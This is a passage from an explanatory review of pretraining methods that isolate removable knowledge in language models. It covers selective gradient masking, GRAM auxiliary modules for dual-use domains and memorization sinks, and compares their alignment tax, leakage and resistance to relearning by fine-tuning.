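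The full model had trained on every biology article, yet it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model with 15% of the compute. The weakly filtered model, which had trained on none of those articles, matched an ordinary model with 5%. Training on the biology articles under full masking therefore raised effective compute about threefold, compared with about twentyfold without restrictions. The module had to store nearly everything specific to biology in 4.2 million parameters, and the rest of the network could not adapt to support it.

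To reduce this penalty, Shilov and colleagues enlarged the module to 256 MLP units per layer, let biology text update the second MLP matrices and the token embeddings, and put a larger share of general articles in the class known to be free of biology.

| Version | Biology penalty, module on | Biology penalty, module off |
|---|---|---|
| Full masking, 64 units | 85% | 99% |
| Looser masking, 256 units | 30% | 88% |

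Before ablation, the looser version performed close to the baseline outside biology, with a 3% penalty on the adjacent sciences and a 1% improvement on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues describe its removal of biology as only modestly weaker than filtering's, but the difference is substantial when measured in compute. On biology, the ablated model was equivalent to a baseline trained with 12% of the compute, and the weakly filtered model to one trained with 5%. A developer could accept weaker removal in exchange for two usable models from one run, but would give up the main advantage of the default version, which removed more biology than filtering did.

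The looser version changed three settings at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. If most of the improvement came from the larger module, a developer might be able to keep strict masks and reserve more units. Shilov and colleagues present these results as early findings and don't settle which configuration is best.

### Missing labels in a bilingual model

The Wikipedia experiment can't show how well the method works at a given rate of missing labels, because nobody knows how much biology is hidden in the unlabelled articles. To test this, Shilov and colleagues used simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish stories as the forget set. A language model had translated them from the English originals. Since the researchers knew the language of every story, they could hide the labels of any share they chose.

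The largest model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens, more than half of them Spanish. In each layer, its module again consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP units, of which there were 2,048 this time.

When every label was present, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as selective gradient masking and harmed English less. When some labels were missing, selective gradient masking produced a higher Spanish loss than either filtering or the original gradient routing at every rate tested, and it harmed English less than the original gradient routing did. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, it removed Spanish almost as completely as a perfect filter, but its English loss was about what the model with the 99% filter had reached after 80% of its training. The tax relative to filtering was therefore around 20%, compared with 14% or 17% in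 the Wikipedia experiment.

The classifier can also mistake English stories for Spanish. Filtering discards these stories, while selective gradient masking still uses them to train the module. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. Filtering gave better English performance over most of the range of error rates, but its lead shrank as the classifier got worse. Masking's advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

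#### Leakage

To measure how much Spanish reached the general parameters, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the Spanish loss. They then took the loss of the ablated model, read off the number of tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss, and divided:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training data}}$$

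Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. With a fifth of the Spanish data unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was about 0.007 in this case and between 0.005 and 0.02 for all rates of missing labels up to 40%.

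Leakage fell steadily as Shilov and colleagues increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continues, the method will become more tolerant of bad labels as models grow. They contrast this with filtering, citing evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stays roughly constant with scale. A filter for a larger model would then have to catch a larger fraction of the bad documents.

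The size of this effect is uncertain for several reasons. The models span only an eightfold range in size, and the module stayed the same size as they grew, so its share of the MLP units fell from an eighth to a thirty-second. The leakage calculation also omits the correction for words that ablation makes unreasonably improbable, so the Spanish loss may be too high and the leakage too low. Spanish is also easy to isolate because it shares few words with English, whereas biology shares most of its vocabulary with other subjects, and nobody measured leakage in the Wikipedia model.

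### Evidence for absorption in the gradients

If absorption explains the low leakage, unlabelled Spanish stories should mostly change the module even without a mask. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained with complete labels. They ran new stories through it without masks and recorded the gradient norm for each group of parameters, divided by the norm of those parameters, $\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$, so that they could fairly compare a small module with a large remainder.

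Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the general parameters, and English stories did the opposite. The module's gradients were also much larger for Spanish than for English. These measurements are more direct evidence than Cloud and colleagues had, because they show where unlabelled text would change the network.

But the general parameters had gradients of similar size for both languages, only slightly larger for English. If only size mattered, a good deal of Spanish should have leaked into them. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too. For instance, training on Spanish stories might mainly update the general parameters to store information about plots and characters, which are the same in both languages.

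The test also used a network that had already separated the two languages using perfect labels, so it shows that an established module attracts related text, but not how reliably a module forms when many labels are missing from the start. Roland and colleagues later found a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, in a 400-million-parameter model trained with half the labels missing. They too attribute the result to absorption, but say the explanation still needs direct investigation.

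### Resistance to relearning

Shilov and colleagues tried to restore biology by fine-tuning all of each model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until the biology loss matched the unfiltered baseline's. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and ablated models each took 350. At 260,000 biology tokens per step, 350 steps used about 92 million. The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have to repeat a large part of the original training on biology.

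For the comparison at equal general weakness described earlier, Shilov and colleagues took the weakly filtered model after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000. At those points, both were slightly worse at general knowledge than the finished ablated model. (This is also a rough check on the tax. It puts the ablated model a little under 12% behind weak filtering and 17% behind strict filtering, close to the figures from the scaling curve.)

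The ablated model only tied with the weakly filtered one in that comparison, so general weakness may account for its small lead over weak filtering in the first test, but not for the sevenfold difference from RMU. The ablated model's biology loss also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two converged. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that some of the biology had been suppressed only superficially, while most was harder to recover.

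Some methods may resist relearning better than filtering does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of web text, then occasionally updated the model on some of them to make it worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. Relearning was still easy, since it took only 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet compared their method with selective gradient masking.

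### Small models and larger ones

Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones and have no mixture-of-experts layers. Biology makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous knowledge probably does of ordinary training data, and neither biology articles nor Spanish stories are realistic stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The models were also too small for tests such as WMDP, so all the evidence comes from measuring loss. An attacker could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

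*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* addresses some of these limits by applying similar masks to large mixture-of-experts models. Text on the hazardous subject updates only the newly added experts and the routers, while general text bypasses those experts. The method starts with trained models that already have hazardous knowledge spread throughout, so it also needs a light round of RMU after the new experts are removed.

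The loss in general performance was again concentrated in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Removing biology lowered MMLU scores from 82.4% to 77.2% in Qwen3.5, from 85.0% to 81.0% in Intern-S2 and from 74.3% to 68.7% in Gemma 4. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease. In one clear exception, removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning afterwards brought it back to 69.9%.

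With the new experts in place, the models did much better on the hazardous subjects than one might expect from the 85% penalty in the Wikipedia experiment. They scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models after both had the same fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that the module in the Wikipedia model had to learn biology from scratch, whereas the new experts were copied from models that had already learned the hazardous subjects with every parameter available. They started as copies of the experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text by the widest margin.

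## Auxiliary modules tested from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues, mainly at AE Studio and working with Anthropic, have measured the tax most extensively. Their method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), gives a network one small removable module for each sensitive subject. They trained these networks at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On general text, each did as well as an unconstrained network that had completed 90–96% of its training. Compared with a network trained on filtered data, each lost at most about 3% of its effective compute.

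### How GRAM divides the learning

Every MLP layer in a GRAM network contains a large core MLP, which is always active, and a much smaller MLP for each domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

$$h(x) = M_{\text{core}}(x) + \sum_i g_i\,M_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $M_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Because the core is always on, the modules don't each have to learn grammar and common vocabulary, whereas DEMix's separate experts did.

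What the network learns from a batch of text depends on the label:

- On text from a domain such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch. The core learns from it only with a certain probability, the *auxiliary spread*. At a spread of 0.3, the core learns from about three virology batches in ten.
- On general text, the core always makes the prediction and always learns. With a probability known as *core robustness*, the training program also switches on one module at random. That module adds its output to the prediction but does not learn from the batch.

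At a spread of 0, labelled virology text never changes the core, as in selective gradient masking. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM in this strict form. But the main experiments used a spread of 0.3 for children's stories and 0.5 for realistic text, so the core learned from much of the data that the modules were supposed to contain.

### The price of isolation

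Roland and colleagues varied only the auxiliary spread in the stories test described earlier, so the results show the tax most directly. The four topics with modules were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives compute ratios relative to an ordinary network trained on all the stories. For the last column, they tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning for 75 steps on 128 short samples from each.

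| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, spread 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

A higher spread improves general performance but weakens removal. At a spread of 1, every story updates the core, and brief fine-tuning restores the removed topics almost completely. At a spread of 0, removal is strongest, but the network reaches only 0.88 on a topic even with that topic's module on. The module then has to learn everything about the topic that the core can't learn from other stories, with only 192 hidden units per layer.

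Much of the tax on general stories may come from the core getting fewer training updates. If the topics are about equally common, the four with modules make up a twelfth of the stories, so at a spread of 0 the core misses about 8% of the updates it would get at a spread of 1. Its compute ratio is 0.07 lower at a spread of 0 than at a spread of 1.

Runs with more modules fit this explanation. Roland and colleagues trained networks with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 modules, always drawing 20% of the training tokens from the topics that had modules. At a spread of 0.3, the core missed about 14% of its updates, compared with roughly 6% in the main stories test. The core's compute ratio was about 0.88, down from 0.94 in that test, and stayed roughly constant as the number of modules grew. The ratio for retained topics also held steady, at 0.89 to 0.91. Removal got slightly weaker with more modules, probably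 because each topic had a smaller share of the data.

Missed updates can't explain the whole tax, since the ratio was still 0.97 when the core missed none. The core was also 9% narrower than the baseline's MLP, and training it to work both with and without modules added to the tax.

The difference between GRAM's 0.94 and filtering's 0.96 comes from averaging over five versions of the model, one that lacks all four topics and four that each keep one. For the version that lacks all four, the two methods score nearly the same, 0.940 for GRAM and 0.946 for filtering. Training a filtered network on one more topic also improves its performance on general stories, to 0.976 when that topic is bygone eras. Switching on a GRAM module barely changes general performance.

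GRAM also removed each topic about as well as filtering did. With all four modules off, the compute ratio was 0.61 on deadlines, 0.69 on alien encounters, 0.85 on cultural traditions and 0.90 on bygone eras. Filtering came within 0.03 of each figure, so a network evidently learns most of what it needs for a story set in the past from other stories. One sample story begins with a character named Samuel hearing a strange whirring sound. The network continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

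### A core that works with and without modules

Core robustness must be neither too low nor too high, and its two extremes produced the lopsided results mentioned earlier. At 0, the core's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.87 when a developer switches on a module, because the module adds outputs that were present during the core's training only for stories on the module's topic. At 1, the core comes to depend on the extra outputs, and its ratio is 0.79 when all the modules are deleted.

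When core robustness is between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio on general stories is about 0.93 whether or not a module is on. The developer gives up about 0.05 in this ratio for a core that works both ways. A developer who planned to delete every module and never offer the full model could leave core robustness at 0 and avoid this part of the alignment tax. Removal would be a little weaker, though, because the ratio on removed topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71 as core robustness rose from 0 to 1. The ratio on retained topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92 over the same range.

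### Four dual-use domains at 800 million parameters

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained networks of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. The four domains with modules were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code that a company might want to protect. Each domain supplied 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data.

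Each module had 640 hidden units per layer, a tenth as many as the core, and about 49 million parameters. With one module on, the network used about 6% more parameters per token than the baseline. All four modules together made the network about 25% larger. The researchers shortened the network's training slightly to match the baseline's compute.

The table shows averages over five versions, as in the stories test, with 90% confidence intervals from three runs. *Low-rank adapters* are small add-ons to a filtered network. *MaxEnt* is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed subjects.

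| Method | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| GRAM | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.08 |

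GRAM's tax on general text is about 4% relative to the unfiltered baseline and 3% relative to filtering, but the intervals are too wide to establish either figure. The four domains make up 1% of the data and half of their batches update the core, so the core misses about 0.5% of its updates. Lost training alone would cause a much smaller tax.

GRAM did better than filtering on retained domains. Roland and colleagues attribute this to learning shared between domains, since the GRAM network trained on all four domains and each filtered network trained on at most one. This advantage would matter to a developer who serves trusted users, although part of it may come from how the researchers accumulated gradients.

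With the modules off, GRAM nearly matched filtering on the removed domains, but fine-tuning recovered more knowledge from it. The attacker trained on about half a million tokens per domain, for up to 200 passes. GRAM rose to 0.63 and filtering to 0.58, and their intervals do not overlap. This is probably because half of the domain batches had updated the core, leaving traces that fine-tuning could build on. The gap is small compared with MaxEnt's rise from 0.46 to 0.91, which means that MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

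The compute ratio averaged 0.54 but varied widely between domains. When only the virology module was on, the ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A network without its cybersecurity module therefore still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline had after three-quarters of its training. Leakage into the core explains little of this. The network with low-rank adapters scored 0.72 on the same papers with its cybersecurity adapter off, though none of its active parameters had trained on them. Most of the remaining ability must come from general text and code, which neither method is designed to remove.

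The modules can also be partly active. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1 and found that performance in its domain rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text hardly changed. In sample sentences, deleting the virology module raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely affected grammatical words. This is expected if the core already handles the language around the technical terms.

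### Low-rank adapters as a rival

A developer can get similar flexibility without gradient routing by fine-tuning a separate add-on for each domain on a frozen, filtered network. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes the add-on small by restricting how it can change the network. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it learns

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$, so deleting them restores the original network exactly. At 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues set $r$ to about 128 and adapted only the MLPs, which gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module.

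The adapters matched GRAM in the main test but did worse on children's stories, where their ratio on general stories was 0.84 compared with GRAM's 0.94. Total compute was fixed, so training the adapters left less compute for training the core. This matters less when the domains make up only 1% of the data, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic setting favours adapters. In an earlier conference abstract, they wrote that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final paper, for which they had also tuned the adapters' data mix, they report that the two performed roughly equally in the main test.

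The add-on's architecture seems to make little difference. In networks of 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and the fine-tuned add-ons as small MLPs. Each training method gave about the same results with either architecture, so any advantage of GRAM comes from training the modules alongside the core.

#### Switching on several modules

GRAM's modules work together much better than the adapters, although neither method trains with more than one add-on active. With all four on, GRAM scored 0.95 on virology, 0.95 on cybersecurity, 0.96 on nuclear physics and 0.84 on Lisp, while the adapters scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation. Perhaps core robustness teaches the core to tolerate outputs from modules irrelevant to the text, whereas a frozen network never learns to.

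Turning on several modules together also lowered GRAM's ratio on general text, from 0.96 with only the virology module on to 0.90 with all four, although the intervals for the two figures overlap slightly. The tax on general text is therefore about 10% for a trusted customer who needs every domain. The rival network's ratio fell to 0.76 with all four adapters on. A developer might reduce GRAM's tax by sometimes training with several modules on, but the experiments did not include this.

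#### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's other advantage over adapters appeared in the half-labelled test. Roland and colleagues treated unlabelled text as general text for filtering and the adapters. In GRAM, it ran through the core and all four modules and updated all of them. The researchers also shrank GRAM's core to 95% of the baseline's MLP width and gave each module 1.25%, so the modular network was no larger than the ordinary one.

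| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed far more than filtering did, but did about 3% worse on general text. That 3% may overstate the tax, because a network filtered with complete labels scored only 0.92. The network filtered with half the labels probably did better on general text partly because it had trained on dual-use papers that the filter should have excluded.

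Fine-tuning reduced GRAM's lead on removal from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the unlabelled domain text had evidently changed the core in ways that didn't show until an attacker trained the network further. Labels were also missing from a random half of the data, which makes the task easier than if a classifier consistently missed the same kinds of document. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as a subject for future research.

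### A change of implementation larger than the tax

A large batch of text often doesn't fit in a processor's memory, so the training program splits it into smaller batches, adds up their gradients and makes a single update. This method, called *gradient accumulation*, is a routine detail in an ordinary network but can determine the result in a network with modules.

In the simpler implementation, which Roland and colleagues call uniform accumulation, all the small batches behind an update have the same label and routing. One update may come entirely from virology and the next from general text. In heterogeneous accumulation, each update mixes domains in roughly the proportions of the whole dataset. Gradients from general text must still not reach the modules, so the program runs those modules on copies of their parameters. The copies give the same output but pass no gradient back to the originals.

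Roland and colleagues compared the two implementations at 200 million parameters, with one run of each. Each cell gives the compute ratio with uniform accumulation, then with heterogeneous accumulation. All ratios are relative to an ordinary network with heterogeneous accumulation.

| Network | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 | – |
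| GRAM | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 1.11 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

The change raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, a much larger effect than most of the taxes reported for modular networks. The ordinary network, which has no modules, did almost as badly as GRAM with uniform accumulation, so the 0.75 should not be read as a 25% tax on modular structure. Both probably did badly because each domain makes up only 0.25% of the data. Only about one update in 400 would come from virology, and the hundreds that follow it would adjust the network to fit other data.

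GRAM gained more from the change than the ordinary network did. Roland and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that under uniform accumulation, gradients from general text diluted the modules' training whenever core robustness switched a module on.

The problem affects how to read the 800-million-parameter results. The unfiltered baseline always used heterogeneous accumulation, but GRAM used uniform accumulation. At 200 million parameters, that choice made a difference of 0.05 on general text, enough to account for all of GRAM's 4% tax at 800 million. The filtered networks probably had the same disadvantage on retained domains, which could explain part of their low average of 0.82. For GRAM, the researchers compensated by raising another setting, the *auxiliary factor*, to 3 or 4, which improved performance on retained domains.

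### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the tax grows with scale, Roland and colleagues trained networks at seven sizes, increasing the data along with the parameters. At every size, the four domains together had 1% as much data as the general text. The table gives results for the version that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

| Parameters | General text, filtering | General text, GRAM | Removed domains, filtering | Removed domains, GRAM |
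|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 100 million | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 400 million | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

GRAM's tax on general text, relative to filtering, was between about 0.6% and 3.1% at every size, with no steady trend over a hundredfold increase in parameters. It was 2.0% at 5 billion parameters, where both networks used heterogeneous accumulation. These results are encouraging, but those for 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run. At 800 million, where there were three runs, the uncertainty was larger than the tax.

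On virology, the retained domain, GRAM's compute ratio rose gradually from 0.94 at 50 million parameters to 1.02 at 2 billion, then jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion. Taken literally, the largest network learned virology as well as an ordinary network would with about 50% more training. Roland and colleagues treat the jump as an anomaly. They had switched to heterogeneous accumulation for the largest networks but kept the high auxiliary factor chosen to offset the old problem. They expect a lower factor to bring virology performance close to that of filtering and to improve performance on general text very slightly. The 1.51 is therefore not evidence that modules become more useful as networks grow.

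The modules' share of the parameters also grew with network size. The four modules together added about 5% to the stored parameters at 50 million and 28% at 5 billion. Each module had about a tenth of the core's MLP width at most sizes, but the vocabulary table makes up much of a small network's parameters, so the modules added proportionally less there. With only one module on, the largest network used about 7% more parameters than the core alone.

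#### Why removal gets stronger

Filtering removed more as networks grew, and GRAM followed it closely. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small network mainly learns how language works in general, which it can mostly learn from other text, so losing the virology papers makes little difference. A larger network, they suggest, has already learned the general patterns and gets more of its improvement from facts specific to the domain, which a filtered network can't learn elsewhere.

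*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the same trend when removing medicine from networks of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, its document-level filter reduced effective compute on medicine about 30-fold. In the GRAM experiments, the filtered 2-billion-parameter network lost only a little over half of its effective compute on the removed domains. The two studies convert loss to compute differently, but the gap is probably due more to the data, because an ordinary network trained on very few cybersecurity papers would have less of an advantage over one trained on none.

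These figures are relative to an ordinary network of the same size. Although the compute ratio falls as networks grow, Roland and colleagues point out that larger networks with their modules off were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than smaller ones. If a certain level of knowledge is dangerous, a large enough network might therefore reach it from general text alone, even while falling further behind an ordinary network of the same size.

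Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with network size. After fine-tuning, the figure for the removed domains rose to 1.09 in the smallest GRAM network, slightly above the baseline, but only to 0.45 in the largest. With filtering, the corresponding figures were 1.05 and 0.45. Part of this improvement comes from the design of the test, which gave the attacker about half a million tokens per domain at every network size. That was more than a fifth of the domain's training data at 50 million parameters but only about 0.2% at 5 billion. An attacker whose dataset grew with the network would recover more.

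### Obstacles to using GRAM

The cybersecurity result illustrates entanglement, a problem for both GRAM and filtering. If a network can learn most of what it needs to predict security papers from ordinary programming text, a developer would have to remove some of that text too, and the network would get worse at programming. Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

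It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training, in which developers turn a network that predicts text into an assistant. If instruction tuning updates the core on medical questions, for example, it could teach the core some of the knowledge that the virology module was meant to hold. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to the post-training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it routed updates into add-ons to a frozen model, so it doesn't settle the question. The paper also found only weak evidence of absorption, the effect that Roland and colleagues use to explain GRAM's success with missing labels.

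All the GRAM results are based on loss, so a cybersecurity ratio of 0.76 could mean that the model's ability to find software flaws is almost intact or badly damaged.

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reposted their summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning after release or work out the missing knowledge themselves. The reply was that filtering faces the same problem and is still worthwhile. An attacker might have to give the model millions of tokens of virology, and the developer of a closed model could notice this and intervene. That defence would not work for an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run unsupervised.

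Developers could use the method for open-weights models by deleting the dual-use modules before releasing the rest of the network. In a July 2026 statement on such models, Anthropic cited its research with AE Studio as an example of methods that might make them safer. GRAM has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says "we're not sure it ever will be."

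## Isolating individual facts and memorised text

Copyright and privacy requests concern single articles, novels or phone numbers, which are much smaller units than a subject like virology. Giving each one its own module would be impractical, because at 100 neurons per article, Wikipedia's 6 million articles would need 600 million neurons in every layer. Researchers have instead given each document a small set of neurons from a shared pool, so the sets overlap. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, this has not clearly reduced general ability. However, it limits how much the model can memorise, and it removes only what a document does not share with others.

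### Why memorised text is hard to cut out later

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 more that each appeared 128 times. The model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. When they used two existing methods to find and delete the neurons responsible, the model also got worse at predicting new stories. The damage was smaller when the memorised text consisted of random tokens.

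Their explanation is that a network memorises an ordinary story with the same features it uses to predict other stories. They prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, in which training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Let $W^*$ be the weights without the memorised story, $\Delta$ the size of the change in prediction that memorising it requires, and $\sigma_i$ the strengths of the $k$ directions already in use. Then

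$$\lVert W_{\text{separate}}\rVert^2 = \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + \Delta^2, \qquad \lVert W_{\text{mixed}}\rVert^2 \le \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + \frac{2\Delta}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i + \frac{\Delta^2}{k+1}.$$

If the existing strengths are small, the mixed solution has the lower sum of squares, because one change of size 1 adds 1, while ten changes of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

The researchers first tried to prevent the mixing with gradient masks. Repeated stories updated only a group of memorisation neurons, and all other stories updated only the general ones. The masked model had a higher loss on new stories than an ordinary one even before ablation. Ablating the memorisation neurons did more damage the longer training went on, because the general neurons had come to depend on their output.

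This was a harsh test of masking because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made up 39% of the training examples if the model saw each unrepeated story once. Biology made up only 3.7% of the Wikipedia data that Shilov and colleagues used, and their method also trained the general parameters with the module switched off.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues then stopped masking gradients and instead controlled which neurons were active. They adapted a technique from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), which ties particular neurons to individual training examples. In their small model, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and always active. The other 30%, about 1,230 per layer, form a pool of *sinks*. The document's identity determines which sinks are active, so the same 370 or so are active each time it appears. Every active neuron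 is trained normally.

No rule keeps memorised text out of the shared neurons. The method relies on their forgetting it, because every other document also updates them. In a simplified version of the paper's analysis, suppose a document appears $k$ times in $N$ training examples. Each appearance strengthens the memory by $g$, and each other document that updates the same neurons weakens it by $f$. If a fraction $p$ of the other documents use a given sink, the memory that remains is roughly

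$$\text{shared: } kg - (N-k)f, \qquad \text{sinks: } kg - p\,(N-k)f.$$

With 128 appearances in 32,800 examples, $g = 1$, $f = 0.01$ and $p = 0.3$, forgetting removes up to 327 units from the shared neurons, enough to erase the 128 they gained. The sinks also gain 128 but lose only 98, so they keep 30. Grammar survives in the shared neurons because almost every document reinforces it.

After the researchers deleted all the sinks, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so much of the memorised text remained.

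They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, plus 5,000 repeated children's stories. Loss on new stories was again comparable to that of ordinary training. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories.

These comparisons may understate how much the sinks worsen a model's fit to data. The larger models trained on only one to three tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20, so they probably had plenty of spare capacity for the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues also tried up to 12 combinations of pool size and sink activation for their method, but only one configuration for the ordinary models. In the children's stories test, smaller models had a larger increase in loss relative to an ordinary model, as one would expect if the sinks use capacity that a small network needs.

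The method also depends on identifying repetitions of the same document. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions were misidentified, but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%.

### Six million removable articles

Deleting every sink removes memorised text in general, but a publisher may want only one article removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended the design in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* so that each source can be removed on its own. They call the resulting models NULLs.

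They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on seven passes through Wikipedia, about 32 billion tokens in total, and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for any one article. There are about $10^{232}$ ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, enough to give every article a different set. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink is active for about 75,000 articles.

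To make the model forget an article, the operator stops activating that article's sinks and activates those of the most similar article instead. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if, after adjusting for length, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the average for plausible wrong answers. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts that appeared only there and hardly affected facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods that rely on further training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

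For general ability, they compared NULLs with a standard transformer that had the same number of parameters.

| Test | NULLs | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

The average is half a point higher for NULLs, but the published standard deviations imply an uncertainty of about 0.9 points in that difference, so NULLs could still be about a point worse. Winogrande scores are also close to the 50% that guessing would give. NULLs uses only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in each layer on any one token, so matching a standard transformer is either impressive or a sign that these tests are too insensitive. Loss on general text would have been a more precise measure.

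The model also recalled facts specific to one article about as well as the standard transformer did, but this depends on having enough sinks. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing the active sinks per article from 50 to 250, with the same degree of overlap, raised the average ratio from about 1 to 5.8. Shrinking the pool so that articles overlapped more reduced recall and let slightly more knowledge leak into the shared neurons. Dividing the data more finely therefore requires either more parameters or accepting some loss of recall.

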